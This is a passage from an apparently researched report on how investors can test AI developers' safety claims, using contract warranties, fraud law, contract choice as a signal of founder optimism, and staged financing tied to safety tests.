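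Whether the company must pay for an honest mistake depends on how the warranty is worded. If the company warrants that no deletion has occurred, it bears the risk of being wrong. Adding "to the company's knowledge" limits its responsibility to what certain people knew or should have known. In the NVCA contract, those people are the senior officers who report to the chief executive or the board, and the definition assumes they have made a reasonable investigation. They do not include a safety researcher two levels down. An investor who wanted to include that researcher's knowledge would have to add the researcher's name, and the model text provides space for extra names only for the intellectual-property warranties.

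An investor that claims damages for a false warranty may not recover its full loss, because it partly owns the company that pays. According to the law firm Davis Polk, only the company has given warranties in the British model contract since 2023, whereas the 2017 version also bound the founders. Suppose an investor pays £10 million for 20% of a company apparently worth £50 million, but an undisclosed safety flaw means the company is worth only £30 million. The investor has lost £4 million. If the company pays it £4 million in damages, the company's value falls to £26 million and the investor's stake loses another £800,000. The investor therefore recovers a net £3.2 million, provided the company still has £4 million to pay.

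The BVCA contract also limits claims to the amount invested and has a suggested deadline of 18 months for giving notice of a claim. Neither limit applies to fraud or deliberate concealment. A safety flaw that appears only when the assistant reaches millions of users could easily surface after the deadline. A single investor also cannot sue alone without the consent of the lead investor or a majority.

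According to a note in the NVCA contract, American venture investors do not expect to sue companies or founders over statements made in good faith that turn out to be wrong. For those investors, the main benefit of the warranties is the disclosure schedule, but a founder who mistakenly believes that the assistant is safe has nothing to put in it.

Two less prominent clauses in the BVCA contract affect safety claims. In the first, the parties agree that they have relied only on statements in the contract, and they give up claims over other misleading statements unless those were fraudulent. An investor who wants to rely on a safety claim from a pitch or a blog post must therefore get it into the contract. In the second, each investor confirms to the others that it is relying only on the company and its officers and directors. Someone who invested under such a contract because Sequoia did could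 not claim against Sequoia for failing to check.

Buyers of whole companies can often insure against false warranties, which puts the insurer's own money at risk. Foley Hoag's *M&AI* reports that these insurers have begun checking for themselves how companies use AI, and that some policies now contain AI exclusions. An exclusion gives the buyer little protection, but it shows which risks the insurer was unwilling to cover.

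### Do the standard AI warranties reach safety?

The American model contract has an optional warranty on generative AI, which Day Pitney's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Representations and Warranties Emerge in Venture Financing Transactions* described in 2024 as a recent addition. In it, the company states that it uses generative AI tools in line with licences, agreements and the law, and that it has not put sensitive personal data or trade secrets into tools that learn from them. It also states that it has not used generative AI tools to develop important intellectual property in a way that it believes would weaken its ownership.

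These statements are written for a company that uses AI, so a developer whose model helped a stranger plan a cyberattack could sign all of them truthfully. The warranty that the company is not breaking the law would cover unsafe conduct only where a law forbids it. The NVCA updated its documents in October 2025, but Orrick still described the AI warranty in much the same terms in April 2026. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) highlights changes concerning payment in instalments, national security and corporate governance.

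The British contract goes further. UK Private Capital's *Model Documents for Early Stage Investments* (2025) lists AI warranties among its February 2025 changes. Orrick, which helped revise the documents, writes that the warranties apply to all AI and machine learning. The company must warrant that it collected its data lawfully, has governance policies and can explain the system's decisions to a regulator. It must also warrant that its AI systems do not produce inaccurate or biased results, pose a risk or cause harm.

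| Subject | US model (NVCA) | UK model (BVCA), as Orrick describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI tools that the company uses | All AI and machine learning |
| Training data | Only through general warranties on law and intellectual property | Lawful collection, including web scraping, and records of where data came from |
| Confidential inputs | Yes | Through rules on data protection |
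| Ownership of AI-assisted work | Yes | Through the general intellectual-property warranties |
| Governance policies | No | Yes |
| Inaccurate, biased or harmful behaviour | No | Yes |

The British wording therefore covers model safety, but few developers could sign it without exceptions. Every language model sometimes produces inaccurate results, and even a risk that a developer rates as "low" is not zero. A careful developer would list its known failures in the disclosure letter, and the investor would then have no claim over them. A careless developer might sign without listing anything, and if something went wrong, the two sides could argue over whether a system that works well for nearly everyone "poses a risk". The warranty is more useful for prompting discussion of failures than as a promise of safety.

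Both contracts are starting points for early investment rounds, and the parties can delete any clause. Orrick tells founders that the model warranties reflect investors' interests and that founders should negotiate them. It also suggests that listing exceptions may make a better impression than arguing over the wording, because the list shows that the company has thought about the risks.

Investors had tried a voluntary approach first. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit, published Responsible AI commitments for start-ups and their investors, with support from the US Department of Commerce. Dozens of venture firms signed. The commitments covered internal support for responsible AI, transparency, forecasts of risks and benefits, safety testing and continued improvement. They were not legally binding, and some investors and founders objected that they would slow start-ups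 down.

No public record appears to show whether signatory firms ever refused a deal or changed its terms because of the commitments. The standard American contract suggests that the commitments had little influence. Its October 2024 version, published almost a year after them, has an AI warranty about licences, confidential data and ownership, but none about safety testing or risk forecasts.

### False claims, opinions and forecasts

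A founder who lies to investors can face a fraud case as well as a claim for breach of warranty. US law prohibits fraud in the sale of shares, including shares in private companies, and the authorities have applied that ban to what Orrick calls "AI-washing", or overstating what a company's AI can do.

In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. Saniger had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that Nate's AI could complete online purchases without human help, except in unusual cases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand. They also alleged that he had restricted access to the internal automation figures.

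An investor who tested Nate by buying something would have received the goods, because a person would have placed the order. The test would have shown that the app worked but not how. To find the alleged fraud, the investor would have needed to see the internal figures or talk to the staff who handled the orders. A safety test has the same limitation if employees secretly filter a model's answers during a demonstration.

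The SEC had settled a similar case in January 2025 with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC, Presto claimed that the system removed the need for human order-taking, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. The SEC ordered the company not to break the rules again but did not fine it.

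Both cases concerned what a product could do rather than whether it was safe. They were also relatively simple, because somebody could count the orders that needed a person. If a developer told investors "we have had no serious incidents" while its log contained five, that statement could be checked the same way. To prove fraud, the authorities would generally also have to show that the founder knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

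A stated belief, such as "We believe the risk is low", is much harder to attack than a statement of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), a company had told investors it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over them. The US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion, for example that its own lawyers had advised the opposite. The case concerned documents for a public share offering, and lower courts have since applied its reasoning to other securities cases.

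To win a case over a safety claim, the investor would have to show that the developer did not hold its stated belief, or that it hid facts that conflict with the basis a reasonable investor would expect that belief to have. If a company called the risk low without disclosing that its safety team had advised against release, the omission might be enough. If the safety team had also wrongly believed the risk was low, the investor would probably lose.

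Forecasts are even harder to challenge. Under the BVCA contract, the company warrants that the factual information in its business plan is true in all material respects, as far as it knows. For its financial forecasts, it warrants only that it prepared them carefully and in good faith, and that it knows of nothing since then that disproves them. A forecast that next year's assistant will be safe would probably get the same limited warranty.

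An investor can still ask for warranties about the facts behind an opinion or a forecast. The company could warrant that it has handed over every result from a named test, that nobody on the safety team has objected in writing to the release, and that it has budgeted a stated sum for safety work next year.

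## What does a founder's acceptance of conditions reveal?

An investor can also learn from the terms a founder is willing to accept. Suppose the founder of the file-assistant company insists that the product is safe. The investor proposes that the founder deposit $1 million of personal savings and lose it if the assistant fails an independent test. If safe assistants pass the test 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%, a founder with a safe assistant would lose $100,000 on average, while one who is bluffing would lose $900,000 on average.

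Economists call this signalling if the founder volunteers the deposit, and screening if the investor proposes it and sees who agrees. Either way, the investor can tell a bluffer from an honest founder only if the condition costs the bluffer more. A glossy $1 million safety report would not help, because it costs both the same.

Founders who keep a large stake in their own company send a signal of this kind, since a stake in a bad company is worth little. *Entrepreneurial Optimism and the Market for New Issues* (2015) explains that the signal is costly even for founders with good projects, because they carry risk they would rather sell. It also notes that signalling depends on founders judging their own projects accurately, but earlier research finds that they are typically too optimistic.

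### Two contracts

Suppose a developer's product is worth $400 million if it is safe and nothing if it is unsafe. The founder also gains $20 million personally, through salary and reputation, if the investor releases the full funding. The investor offers a choice:

- Contract A pays everything at once and leaves the founder with 60% of the company.
- Contract B leaves the founder with 70%, but the investor withholds the rest of the money unless the product passes a test. Safe systems pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 10%. If the product fails, the company cannot finish it and the founder gets nothing.

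Let q be the founder's estimate of the chance that the product is safe. Under contract A, the founder expects to receive 0.6 × $400 million × q plus the guaranteed $20 million, or 240q + 20 in millions of dollars.

Under contract B, a founder whose safe product passes receives 0.7 × $400 million + $20 million, or $300 million. A safe product passes 90% of the time, so it is worth $270 million to the founder on average. An unsafe product has a 10% chance of bringing in the $20 million, so it is worth $2 million on average. The founder expects 270q + 2(1 − q), or 268q + 2, million dollars. Contract B is better for the founder when 28q is greater than 18, or when q is above about 64%.

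Suppose the investor meets three groups of founders. Some correctly believe that their system is safe. Others, the bluffers, know that theirs is not. The rest, the optimists, believe theirs has a 90% chance of being safe, when the true chance is 30%.

| Group | Share of founders | Believed chance of safety | True chance of safety | Founder expects from A | Founder expects from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
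| Right about safety | 20% | 100% | 100% | $260 million | $270 million | B |
| Bluffers | 30% | 0% | 0% | $20 million | $2 million | A |
| Optimists | 50% | 90% | 30% | $236 million | $243.2 million | B |

Of 100 founders, the 20 who are right and 15 of the 50 optimists have safe systems. All 35 are among the 70 who choose contract B, so a founder who chooses B has a 50% chance of having a safe system, compared with 35% for all founders. On average, 31.5 of the 35 safe systems in this group and 3.5 of the 35 unsafe ones then pass the test, so 90% of the systems that pass are safe.

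The choice of contract removed the bluffers, but the investor needed the test to find most of the optimists' unsafe systems. How much an investor learns from the choice depends on the mix of founders. Without optimists, only founders with safe systems would choose B. If there were optimists but no bluffers, everyone would choose B, and the investor would learn nothing until the test.

The optimists also lose money by overestimating the chance that their product is safe. At the true chance of 30%, contract A is worth $92 million to them and contract B only $82.4 million, so choosing B costs them $9.6 million on average.

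### The choice sorts founders by belief

A more cautious founder can even look worse than an optimist. Suppose a founder correctly estimates a 50% chance that the system is safe, and chooses contract A because it has an expected payoff of $140 million, compared with $136 million for contract B. An investor who treats choosing A as a sign of bluffing would reject this founder and fund optimists whose systems have only a 30% chance of being safe.

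The investor also has to keep offering contract A for the choice to reveal anything. In the original example only bluffers choose it, so an investor who worked this out would withdraw it. The bluffers would then accept contract B, because an expected $2 million is better than nothing. The share of founders who sign and have safe systems would fall back to 35%, and the share of systems passing the test that are safe would be 83% instead of 90%.

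Adding a deposit to contract B would deter bluffers. If a founder loses $2.5 million when the product fails, a bluffer's expected loss is $2.25 million, slightly more than the $2 million that bluffing is worth. An optimist sees only an 18% chance of failure, so the deposit seems to cost about $450,000, which is trivial next to an expected $243 million.

Raising the deposit above $40 million would make the optimists switch to contract A, if it were still available and they had that much to lose. But a founder who correctly estimated a 90% chance of safety would switch at the same point. Two founders with the same belief, wealth and attitude to risk place the same value on any given contract, so the investor cannot tell from their choices which of them is right.

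### Why optimists accept terms that apply only when things go badly

In *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, Landier and Thesmar (2006) analyse a case in which a strict contract attracts optimists and puts off realists. They studied small businesses and bank loans, so applying their result to AI developers takes some extrapolation.

The model covers two periods. A founder with no money borrows an amount I to start a project, which has an equal chance of being good or bad. At the end of the first period, a good project earns R. A bad one earns R with probability p and otherwise earns nothing, so earning nothing proves the project is bad. Whoever controls the firm then chooses a strategy for the second period. A growth strategy earns another R if the project is good and nothing if it is bad, while a safe strategy earns a smaller amount, L, in either case.

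A realist knows that the project is equally likely to be good or bad, and switches to the safe strategy if it earns nothing in the first period. An optimist is certain that the project is good, so he blames the zero earnings on bad luck and keeps trying to grow. Landier and Thesmar chose this extreme form of optimism for simplicity. They say that milder but still fairly strong optimism gives the same result if the first period's earnings are informative enough.

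The founder can take a long-term loan, due at the end of the second period, or a short-term loan, due after the first. If the firm has earned nothing by the time the short-term loan is due, the founder defaults and the lender takes control. The lender has realistic beliefs and chooses the safe strategy.

Competition among lenders means that they only break even. On the short-term loan, the lender receives the agreed repayment, D, with probability (1 + p)/2 and the safe earnings, L, with probability (1 − p)/2. Setting the expected total equal to the amount lent gives

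I = D(1 + p)/2 + L(1 − p)/2

D = (2I − (1 − p)L)/(1 + p)

Suppose the loan is €100,000, R is €200,000, L is €120,000 and p is 20%. The repayment on the short-term loan is then about €86,700. On the long-term loan, a realist repays €100,000, which the safe strategy always covers.

To an optimist, the short-term loan looks about €13,300 cheaper. The lender can offer the lower repayment because it would collect €120,000 after a default, but the optimist is sure there will be no default and so gives no weight to losing control. A realist would expect to keep €168,000 on average with either loan. However, the short-term loan would leave the realist with nothing 40% of the time, while the long-term loan would always leave at least €20,000. A realist who dislikes risk therefore takes the long-term loan.

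The lender makes no extra profit from the optimist's mistake. Its control after a default also prevents some waste, because the optimist would have chosen growth and earned nothing, while the lender earns €120,000.

Every project in this model has the same 50% chance of being good, so the founder's choice of loan reveals something about the founder's beliefs but nothing about the project. A safety milestone could work the same way in an AI deal. A founder who is certain that the next model will pass its test would happily accept a clause that stops the funding after a failure, in return for a higher share price. In the two-contract example, acceptance was weak evidence of safety because some founders knew that their systems were safe. Few developers could know this when the risk is a rare catastrophe, so eager acceptance may reflect the founder's temperament more than the system's safety.

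Loan covenants may attract optimists for the same reason. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (2020) describes a model in which firms agree to tighter covenants when new information is likely to arrive before the decision on whether to close a project. The effect is stronger for optimistic managers and disappears if the manager and lender start with the same beliefs.

Landier and Thesmar, citing Kaplan and Strömberg, note that venture capital contracts often give investors more control when a company performs badly. The usual explanation is that founders and investors want different things. Landier and Thesmar show that the same terms can arise when both want the company to succeed and disagree only about its chances.

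### What the French loans showed

Landier and Thesmar tested their prediction on French firms that started or changed hands in 1994 and 1998. France's statistical office had asked the owners early on whether they expected the firm to develop, and the researchers compared the answers with later tax records. They counted an answer as an optimistic error if the owner expected development but the firm closed or its sales grew by 3% or less.

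Owners who made optimistic errors used more short-term credit, as the model predicted, but the difference was small. Among 5,474 firms, credit lines' share of bank debt was about three percentage points higher when the owner had been too optimistic than when the owner's forecast was accurate. This difference could also arise because banks give risky firms short loans and those firms then disappoint their owners more often.

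A single wrong forecast is a crude measure of optimism, because an unlucky realist can make one too. Landier and Thesmar therefore used errors that the same owners made three years later to isolate the lasting part of their optimism. The estimated effect rose to 28 percentage points, but the standard error was 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 1 and 55. The method also assumes that the later errors had no other connection with the original loan, an assumption the researchers call "a leap of faith". The Review of Financial Studies later published the research as *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (2009).

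Small businesses in the United States show the same pattern. Dai and Ivanov, in *Entrepreneurial Optimism, Credit Availability, and Cost of Financing*, used a different measure of optimism and found that more optimistic owners used more short-term debt. They found no evidence that banks lent less to these owners.

These results support the idea that optimists accept stricter terms, but the firms had little in common with a large AI developer. The newly created French firms were tiny, and hardly any firms in the sample had venture capital.

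### How common is founder optimism?

In a classic 1985 survey, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners to rate their odds of succeeding (*Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success*, 1988). Some 81% put their chances at seven in ten or better, and 33% said ten in ten. Earlier studies had suggested that fewer than half of new businesses last more than five years under the same owner.

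On average, the owners gave their own business 8.1 chances in ten of succeeding and similar businesses 5.9. About 68% rated their own chances above those of similar businesses, and 5% rated them below.

The survey did not define success, and an owner who sells a business within five years has not necessarily failed. The typical respondent had also been in business for a year. Both points could explain part of the confidence, but not why owners with little education, experience or capital were about as confident as those who were well prepared.

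Cooper and colleagues suggest that people talk up a choice after they have made it. Landier and Thesmar put more weight on who becomes a founder. Suppose 100 employees have equally good business ideas and guess at their value with errors that cancel out on average. Those who guess too high are the most likely to resign and start a company, so the founders are too optimistic as a group even though the 100 employees were not.

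But the French data do not show that most founders are optimists. In Landier and Thesmar's sample, 12% to 23% of owners overestimated their firm's growth, depending on the year and on how much growth counted as development, while 22% to 36% underestimated it.

Hebert (2021), in *Learning from Errors in Entrepreneurship*, found much the same in a later, larger set of French surveys covering more than 200,000 founders. About 21% made optimistic errors and 36% made pessimistic ones.

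The difference probably comes partly from the questions. Cooper and colleagues asked about success in general, whereas the French survey questions were about whether the firm would develop or hire people in the near future. A founder can expect a hard year and still feel certain of succeeding eventually. *Overconfidence*, which draws on earlier research, proposes that most entrepreneurs are overconfident and that many fail as a result. The French results make "most" hard to defend, at least for short-term forecasts.

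Hebert also found that founders who had been too optimistic tended to lower their expectations by the next survey, and that each founder made fewer errors over time. Founders who corrected their errors later had higher sales and employment growth. A developer's beliefs about safety may improve more slowly, because sales figures arrive every year while a rare catastrophe may come without warning.

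Several findings suggest that AI founders could be more optimistic than average. In Landier and Thesmar's data, optimistic errors were more common among owners who were highly educated, had started a business before or were pursuing a new idea. They were less common among owners with experience in the industry. Hebert found that founders became too optimistic after a period of growth, and leading AI companies have grown a great deal. Neither study covered safety, so a founder who is too hopeful about sales might still judge a model's risks realistically.

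### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". This meant finding out how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the work. The company said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over the four years.

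OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said it was "not guaranteed to succeed", but was optimistic that a concentrated effort could solve the problem. It also said that a solution would have to convince the machine-learning and safety community, so the team's own claim of success would not be enough.

Leike gave a rough timetable that month in a podcast interview, Filan's *24 – Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). By mid-2025 the team would want a good idea of which techniques would work. By mid-2026 it would want to have nearly finished an AI system that could do alignment research itself, and that system would help solve the rest of the problem by mid-2027. Leike said the team would have to tell the public if it missed the goal.

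Leike told Filan that he had become significantly more optimistic over the previous two years. He also said that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe, and he wanted independent auditors to check the company's conclusions.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The company said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research, a change that had begun weeks earlier.

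Leike, by contrast, wrote that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership about its priorities, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune (2024) reported that five people familiar with the team's work supported this account and said the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board clashed with its chief executive, Sam Altman. A commentary in Lawfare concluded that OpenAI was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously.

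None of this proves that the original forecast was too optimistic. The four years do not end until July 2027, and a team that loses its leaders and lacks computing power could miss a realistic deadline. OpenAI also never published the odds it gave itself. If an investor had offered it better terms in exchange for a penalty for missing the 2027 deadline, OpenAI's answer might have shown whether its leaders thought success was likely, but not whether they were right.

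More immediately, anyone who had invested because of the goal would have faced the risk that the company's priorities could change after the deal. A covenant on computing power might have helped, since the company's records would show how much the team received, but its wording would have mattered. Lawfare describes the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, but OpenAI promised 20% of what it had secured by July 2023. If its total had doubled every year, that fixed amount would have been 1.25% of the total by 2027.

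### The case for optimism

Optimism can make a company more likely to succeed. The typical owner in Cooper and colleagues' survey worked at least 60 hours a week, and the researchers suggest that confidence may help people put in those hours and keep going when problems arise. They doubt that anyone should try to dampen owners' enthusiasm. They advise owners instead to seek board members and other outsiders who can judge the business more objectively.

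Some useful companies might not exist without optimists. Landier and Thesmar cite a finding that, after ten years, the typical founder earned 35% less than they could have earned in a job. If everyone weighed those odds accurately, fewer people would start companies, and society would lose some inventions whose benefits go mostly to customers. Some useful safety research may also depend on optimists. Leike argued that his team's attempt at alignment would be useful even if the problem proved much harder than he expected, because failure would be evidence of how hard it is.

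An investor therefore has reasons to fund optimists on suitable terms. Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism* draws that lesson from Landier and Thesmar's research, advising investors to account for a founder's optimism when they design the financing. In an earlier version of the research, *Financial Contracting with Optimistic Entrepreneurs*, Thesmar and Landier say that optimism may increase effort but leads to worse decisions about when to change course, because optimists give too little weight to bad news.

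The kind of effort also matters for safety, because an optimist may work hard to launch a product but see little point in making it safer. Suppose the founders in the two-contract example could pay for a repair that would make any unsafe system safe. Under contract A, the repair is worth $240 million to a founder whose system is unsafe and nothing to one whose system is already safe. The optimists think they have only a 10% chance of needing it, so they would pay at most $24 million. The true chance is 70%, so the repair is actually worth $168 million to them.

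The test in Contract B makes an unsafe system more costly to the founder, but the optimists still expect to pass, so the most they would pay for the repair rises only to $26.8 million. They would turn down a $50 million repair under either contract. An investor who wanted the repair done before the test would have to require it in the contract or persuade the founders that they need it.

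## How does paying in stages test a claim?

Optimistic founders will accept a strict contract as readily as founders whose systems are safe, so an investor needs later evidence to tell them apart. Staged financing lets the investor collect that evidence before deciding whether to pay for the rest of the work. Economists compare this to a financial option because the investor can continue if the results are good and stop if they are bad.

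### A project with a test in the middle

Suppose a project costs $20 million now and $80 million later. The finished system is worth $400 million if it is safe and nothing if it is not, and everyone agrees that it has a 30% chance of being safe. To keep the example simple, the investor takes all the value.

An investor who commits the full $100 million at the start expects to receive 0.3 × $400 million, or $120 million, for an average gain of $20 million. Splitting the payment in two does not help by itself, because if no news arrives in between, the investor will still want to pay the remaining $80 million for an expected $120 million.

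Now add a test between the two payments, which safe systems pass 90% of the time. The false-pass rate, f, is the probability that an unsafe system passes. Out of all such projects, 27% are safe and pass (0.3 × 0.9), while a fraction 0.7f are unsafe and pass. If the investor pays the $80 million only after a pass, the project is worth, in millions of dollars,

0.27 × 400 − 80 × (0.27 + 0.7f) − 20 = 66.4 − 56f

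This comes to $60.8 million at a false-pass rate of 10% and $32.8 million at 60%.

The investor gains by withholding money from projects that fail the test. At a 10% false-pass rate, 63% of projects are unsafe and fail the test, and stopping them saves $50.4 million, averaged over all projects. Another 3% are safe but fail anyway. Each of these would have earned $320 million on the second payment, so stopping them costs an average of $9.6 million. The net gain is $40.8 million per project.

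The test result also changes the probability that the system is safe. At a 10% false-pass rate, 34% of projects pass, and about 79% of those (0.27/0.34) are safe. Of the 66% that fail, about 4.5% (0.03/0.66) are safe.

| False-pass rate | Chance of safety after a pass | Chance of safety after a failure | Expected value of finishing after a failure | Does the investor pay after a failure? | Value of the project |
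|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 4.5% | $18.2 million | No | $60.8 million |
| 60% | 39% | 9.7% | $38.7 million | No | $32.8 million |
| 85% | 31% | 22% | $88.9 million | Yes | $20 million |

After a failed test, the investor will still pay $80 million if the chance of safety is above 20%, because 0.2 × $400 million is $80 million. The chance is that high when the false-pass rate is above about 83%. The test is then worthless to the investor, who would fund the project whatever the result.

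At a 60% false-pass rate, the test is useful to the investor, but a system that passes is still more likely to be unsafe than safe. The investor continues because a 39% chance of $400 million is worth far more than $80 million. So receiving the next payment is weak evidence that a company's product is safe.

Staging can also lead investors to fund projects they would otherwise reject. If the chance of safety were only 20%, an investor who paid everything at once would lose $20 million on average. With the test and a 10% false-pass rate, the same project would be worth $31.2 million.

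### New rounds or tranches agreed in advance

*The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) describes two ways investors can stage their payments. In round financing, the company and its investors negotiate a new deal, at a new price, each time the company needs money. In milestone financing, the original contract sets the later payments and the results that trigger them, and the investor has to pay if the company reaches a milestone.

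If investors compete and everyone agrees on the odds, the founder keeps the same share whether one investor agrees to both payments at the start or a new investor makes the second. In the example with a 10% false-pass rate, a project that has passed is worth about $318 million on average, so a new investor would want about 25% of the company for $80 million. The investor who paid the first $20 million would also have wanted about 25%, which the new shares dilute to about 19%. Together the two investors hold about 44%. A single investor who agreed to both payments at the start would expect to pay $47.2 million for a company worth $108 million on average, and would also want about 44%.

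The founder may have only one interested investor when the second payment is due. That investor could demand most of the company, and a founder who expects this has less reason to work hard. Fixing the second tranche's price in advance protects the founder, but it also binds the investor. Suppose the contract for the file assistant requires the second payment if the assistant rarely deletes files without permission. If the assistant passes but the investor then learns that it leaks passwords, the investor may still have to pay. An investor who had waited for a new round could refuse.

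Milestone financing also has an advantage when the two sides disagree widely about the odds, because one contract can cover several outcomes. Bienz and Hirsch cite work by Cuny and Talmor that shows this.

Repullo and Suarez explain in *Venture Capital Finance* that the first contract can include later funding only if the information that arrives in between is verifiable. A new round doesn't have this limitation, because an investor who watched the assistant delete a folder can decline to invest again.

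### How often investors use staging

Investors space their payments more closely when a company is hard to monitor. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies, using the time between funding rounds to measure how often investors checked on them. Investors checked more often in industries that spent more on research, had fewer physical assets, or had high market values relative to the book value of their assets.

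Many AI start-ups resemble the companies that investors reviewed most often, because they spend heavily on research and own little that an investor could sell if they failed. But Gompers studied the general risk that founders would use money badly, so the results do not show that investors examined safety at each round.

In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003), Kaplan and Strömberg read the contracts for 213 rounds of investment in 119 companies by 14 venture capital firms. They could not confirm Gompers's pattern, because none of his industry measures had a statistically significant effect on the time between rounds. They note that their smaller sample may explain this. They did find that founders who had already sold a company or listed one on a stock market tended to go longer between rounds.

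The contracts often tied money or power to later events:

| Contract term | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|
| At least one right depends on a later event, including whether the founder stays | 73% |
| At least one right depends on financial performance | 17% |
| At least one right depends on non-financial performance | 9% |
| The investor holds back part of the agreed money, subject to conditions | 15% |
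| The investor gains control of the board if the company does badly | 18% |
| Voting control can change hands depending on later events | 18% |

Conditional tranches were therefore fairly uncommon, and most had little to do with how well a product worked. Investors tied the release of money to an action, such as hiring a chief executive, in about 9% of rounds and to financial performance in about 4%. They tied it to non-financial performance, the closest category to a safety test, in only about 3%, or seven of the 213 rounds. In one of Kaplan and Strömberg's examples, investors paid a tranche when the company completed new clinical tests.

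Most other companies still faced a form of staging because they would need another round before going public. An investor who wanted to review them sooner could provide less money in the current round.

Among companies raising venture capital for the first time, the median deal was $6.7 million for those with conditional tranches and $3 million for the rest. The companies with conditional tranches received, on average, about half the money at the start. Their investors were also more likely to hold a secure majority of votes (65% compared with 28%). Kaplan and Strömberg suggest that investors may accept conditions that are hard to verify only when they have enough control to decide whether the company has met them. Or founders may want written conditions because the investors have so much control. If the first explanation is right, an investor with little control over an AI developer would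 get less from a vague safety condition than one might expect from these figures.

The 14 firms all had a relationship with the researchers, and most of the deals dated from 1996 to early 1999, so the percentages may not describe venture capital today. For *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2004) read investors' analyses of 67 investments. They found that worries about founders' conduct, and about founders using their importance to the company to demand better terms, helped to explain the contracts, but a wish to share risk did not.

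Bienz and Hirsch later examined 464 financing rounds in 290 companies between 1991 and 2004, using a random sample of investments supported by the German state development bank KfW. Their results suggest that investors and founders relied more on milestones when they expected the founder to have little bargaining power at the next round. Unpredictable development limited their use of milestones, because nobody could say in advance what the company should have achieved.

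Both findings suggest that investors are less likely to set milestones for the leading AI developers, which have many willing investors and do research with uncertain results. Milestones are more likely at a small company with one interested investor and a narrow product, such as the file assistant. This is an extrapolation, since few of the German companies can have resembled a large AI developer.

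### What staging costs

The risk of losing the next payment may make founders work harder, but it also gives them a reason to make early results look better than they are. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, call this "window dressing". In their model, a founder improves short-term performance to reduce the chance that the investor will close the project. The founder of the file assistant could do this by spending months training it on tasks that resemble the test, without fixing its faults on other tasks.

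Suppose manipulating the test raises the false-pass rate in the two-payment example from 10% to 60% and lowers the value of a safe system from $400 million to $380 million. The project's value to the investor then falls from $60.8 million to $27.4 million. Most of the loss comes from the less informative test, and $5.4 million comes from the weaker product. Staging is still better than paying everything at once, which is worth $20 million and gives the founder no reason to manipulate the test. But if the manipulation lowered the value of a safe system by more than about $47 million, the investor would do better to pay everything at once.

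As a remedy, Cornelli and Yosha propose a convertible note or similar security that the investor can choose to exchange for shares. An impressive result makes the investor more likely to convert, which leaves the founder with a smaller part of the profits and so less to gain from exaggerating. In an earlier version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they found that the founder would always manipulate the result if the investor held an ordinary mix of debt and shares.

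Kaplan and Strömberg doubt that real convertible securities work this way. The remedy depends on the investor making the conversion decision before the company's true performance is known. The securities in their sample had no end date, and investors typically converted them only when the company went public or was sold. Good interim results also tended to reduce the investor's share of the company, whereas the theory predicts the opposite. Holding a convertible note may therefore not stop an AI founder from training a model to pass the test.

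Staging can also leave a company with too little money to produce a fair result. Suppose the investor cuts the first payment from $20 million to $15 million, and only 60% of safe systems are then ready to pass in time. With a 10% false-pass rate, this $5 million cut lowers the project's value by almost $24 million, from $60.8 million to $37 million, mostly because the investor closes safe projects that needed more work.

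Companies may also pay less if they receive all their money at the start. An AI developer, for instance, might get a discount by ordering its computing power in bulk. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) weighs such savings against the value of waiting for information and the greater risk that founders will misuse a large sum. In the example, the discount would have to exceed $40.8 million to justify giving up a test with a 10% false-pass rate, but only $12.8 million if the rate were 60%.

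A founder close to a deadline may also drop a slow safety check that the milestone does not require. In Kaplan and Strömberg's sample, about 55% of the conditions, excluding those that required founders to stay with the company, had a specific time limit, usually 12 to 18 months from the first payment. Economic theory predicts such neglect whenever a contract rewards one task and ignores another. The same theory may help explain why companies in volatile, research-heavy industries relied less on performance targets when setting founders' shares and more on whether the founders stayed.

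### When the founder chooses what to report

A founder can also influence the investor without changing any result, by choosing which news to report and when. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a start-up that promises a reporting schedule before it begins work. The project has two stages, such as a prototype and a finished product. The investor pays continuously, cannot see progress and can stop at any time. The product earns money only if the start-up finishes it before a final deadline, perhaps because a competitor is about to enter the market. The start-up benefits from the funding itself, so it wants the payments to last as long as possible.

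Each stage takes 1/λ years on average. If the investor pays c a year towards a product worth v, the ratio

κ = c/(vλ)

measures how costly the project is relative to its possible reward. The start-up reveals more as κ rises, because it has to work harder to persuade the investor.

Suppose the product is worth $400 million, each stage takes one year on average and the final deadline is three years away. The model then gives these results:

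| Cost per year | What the start-up promises to report |
|---|---|
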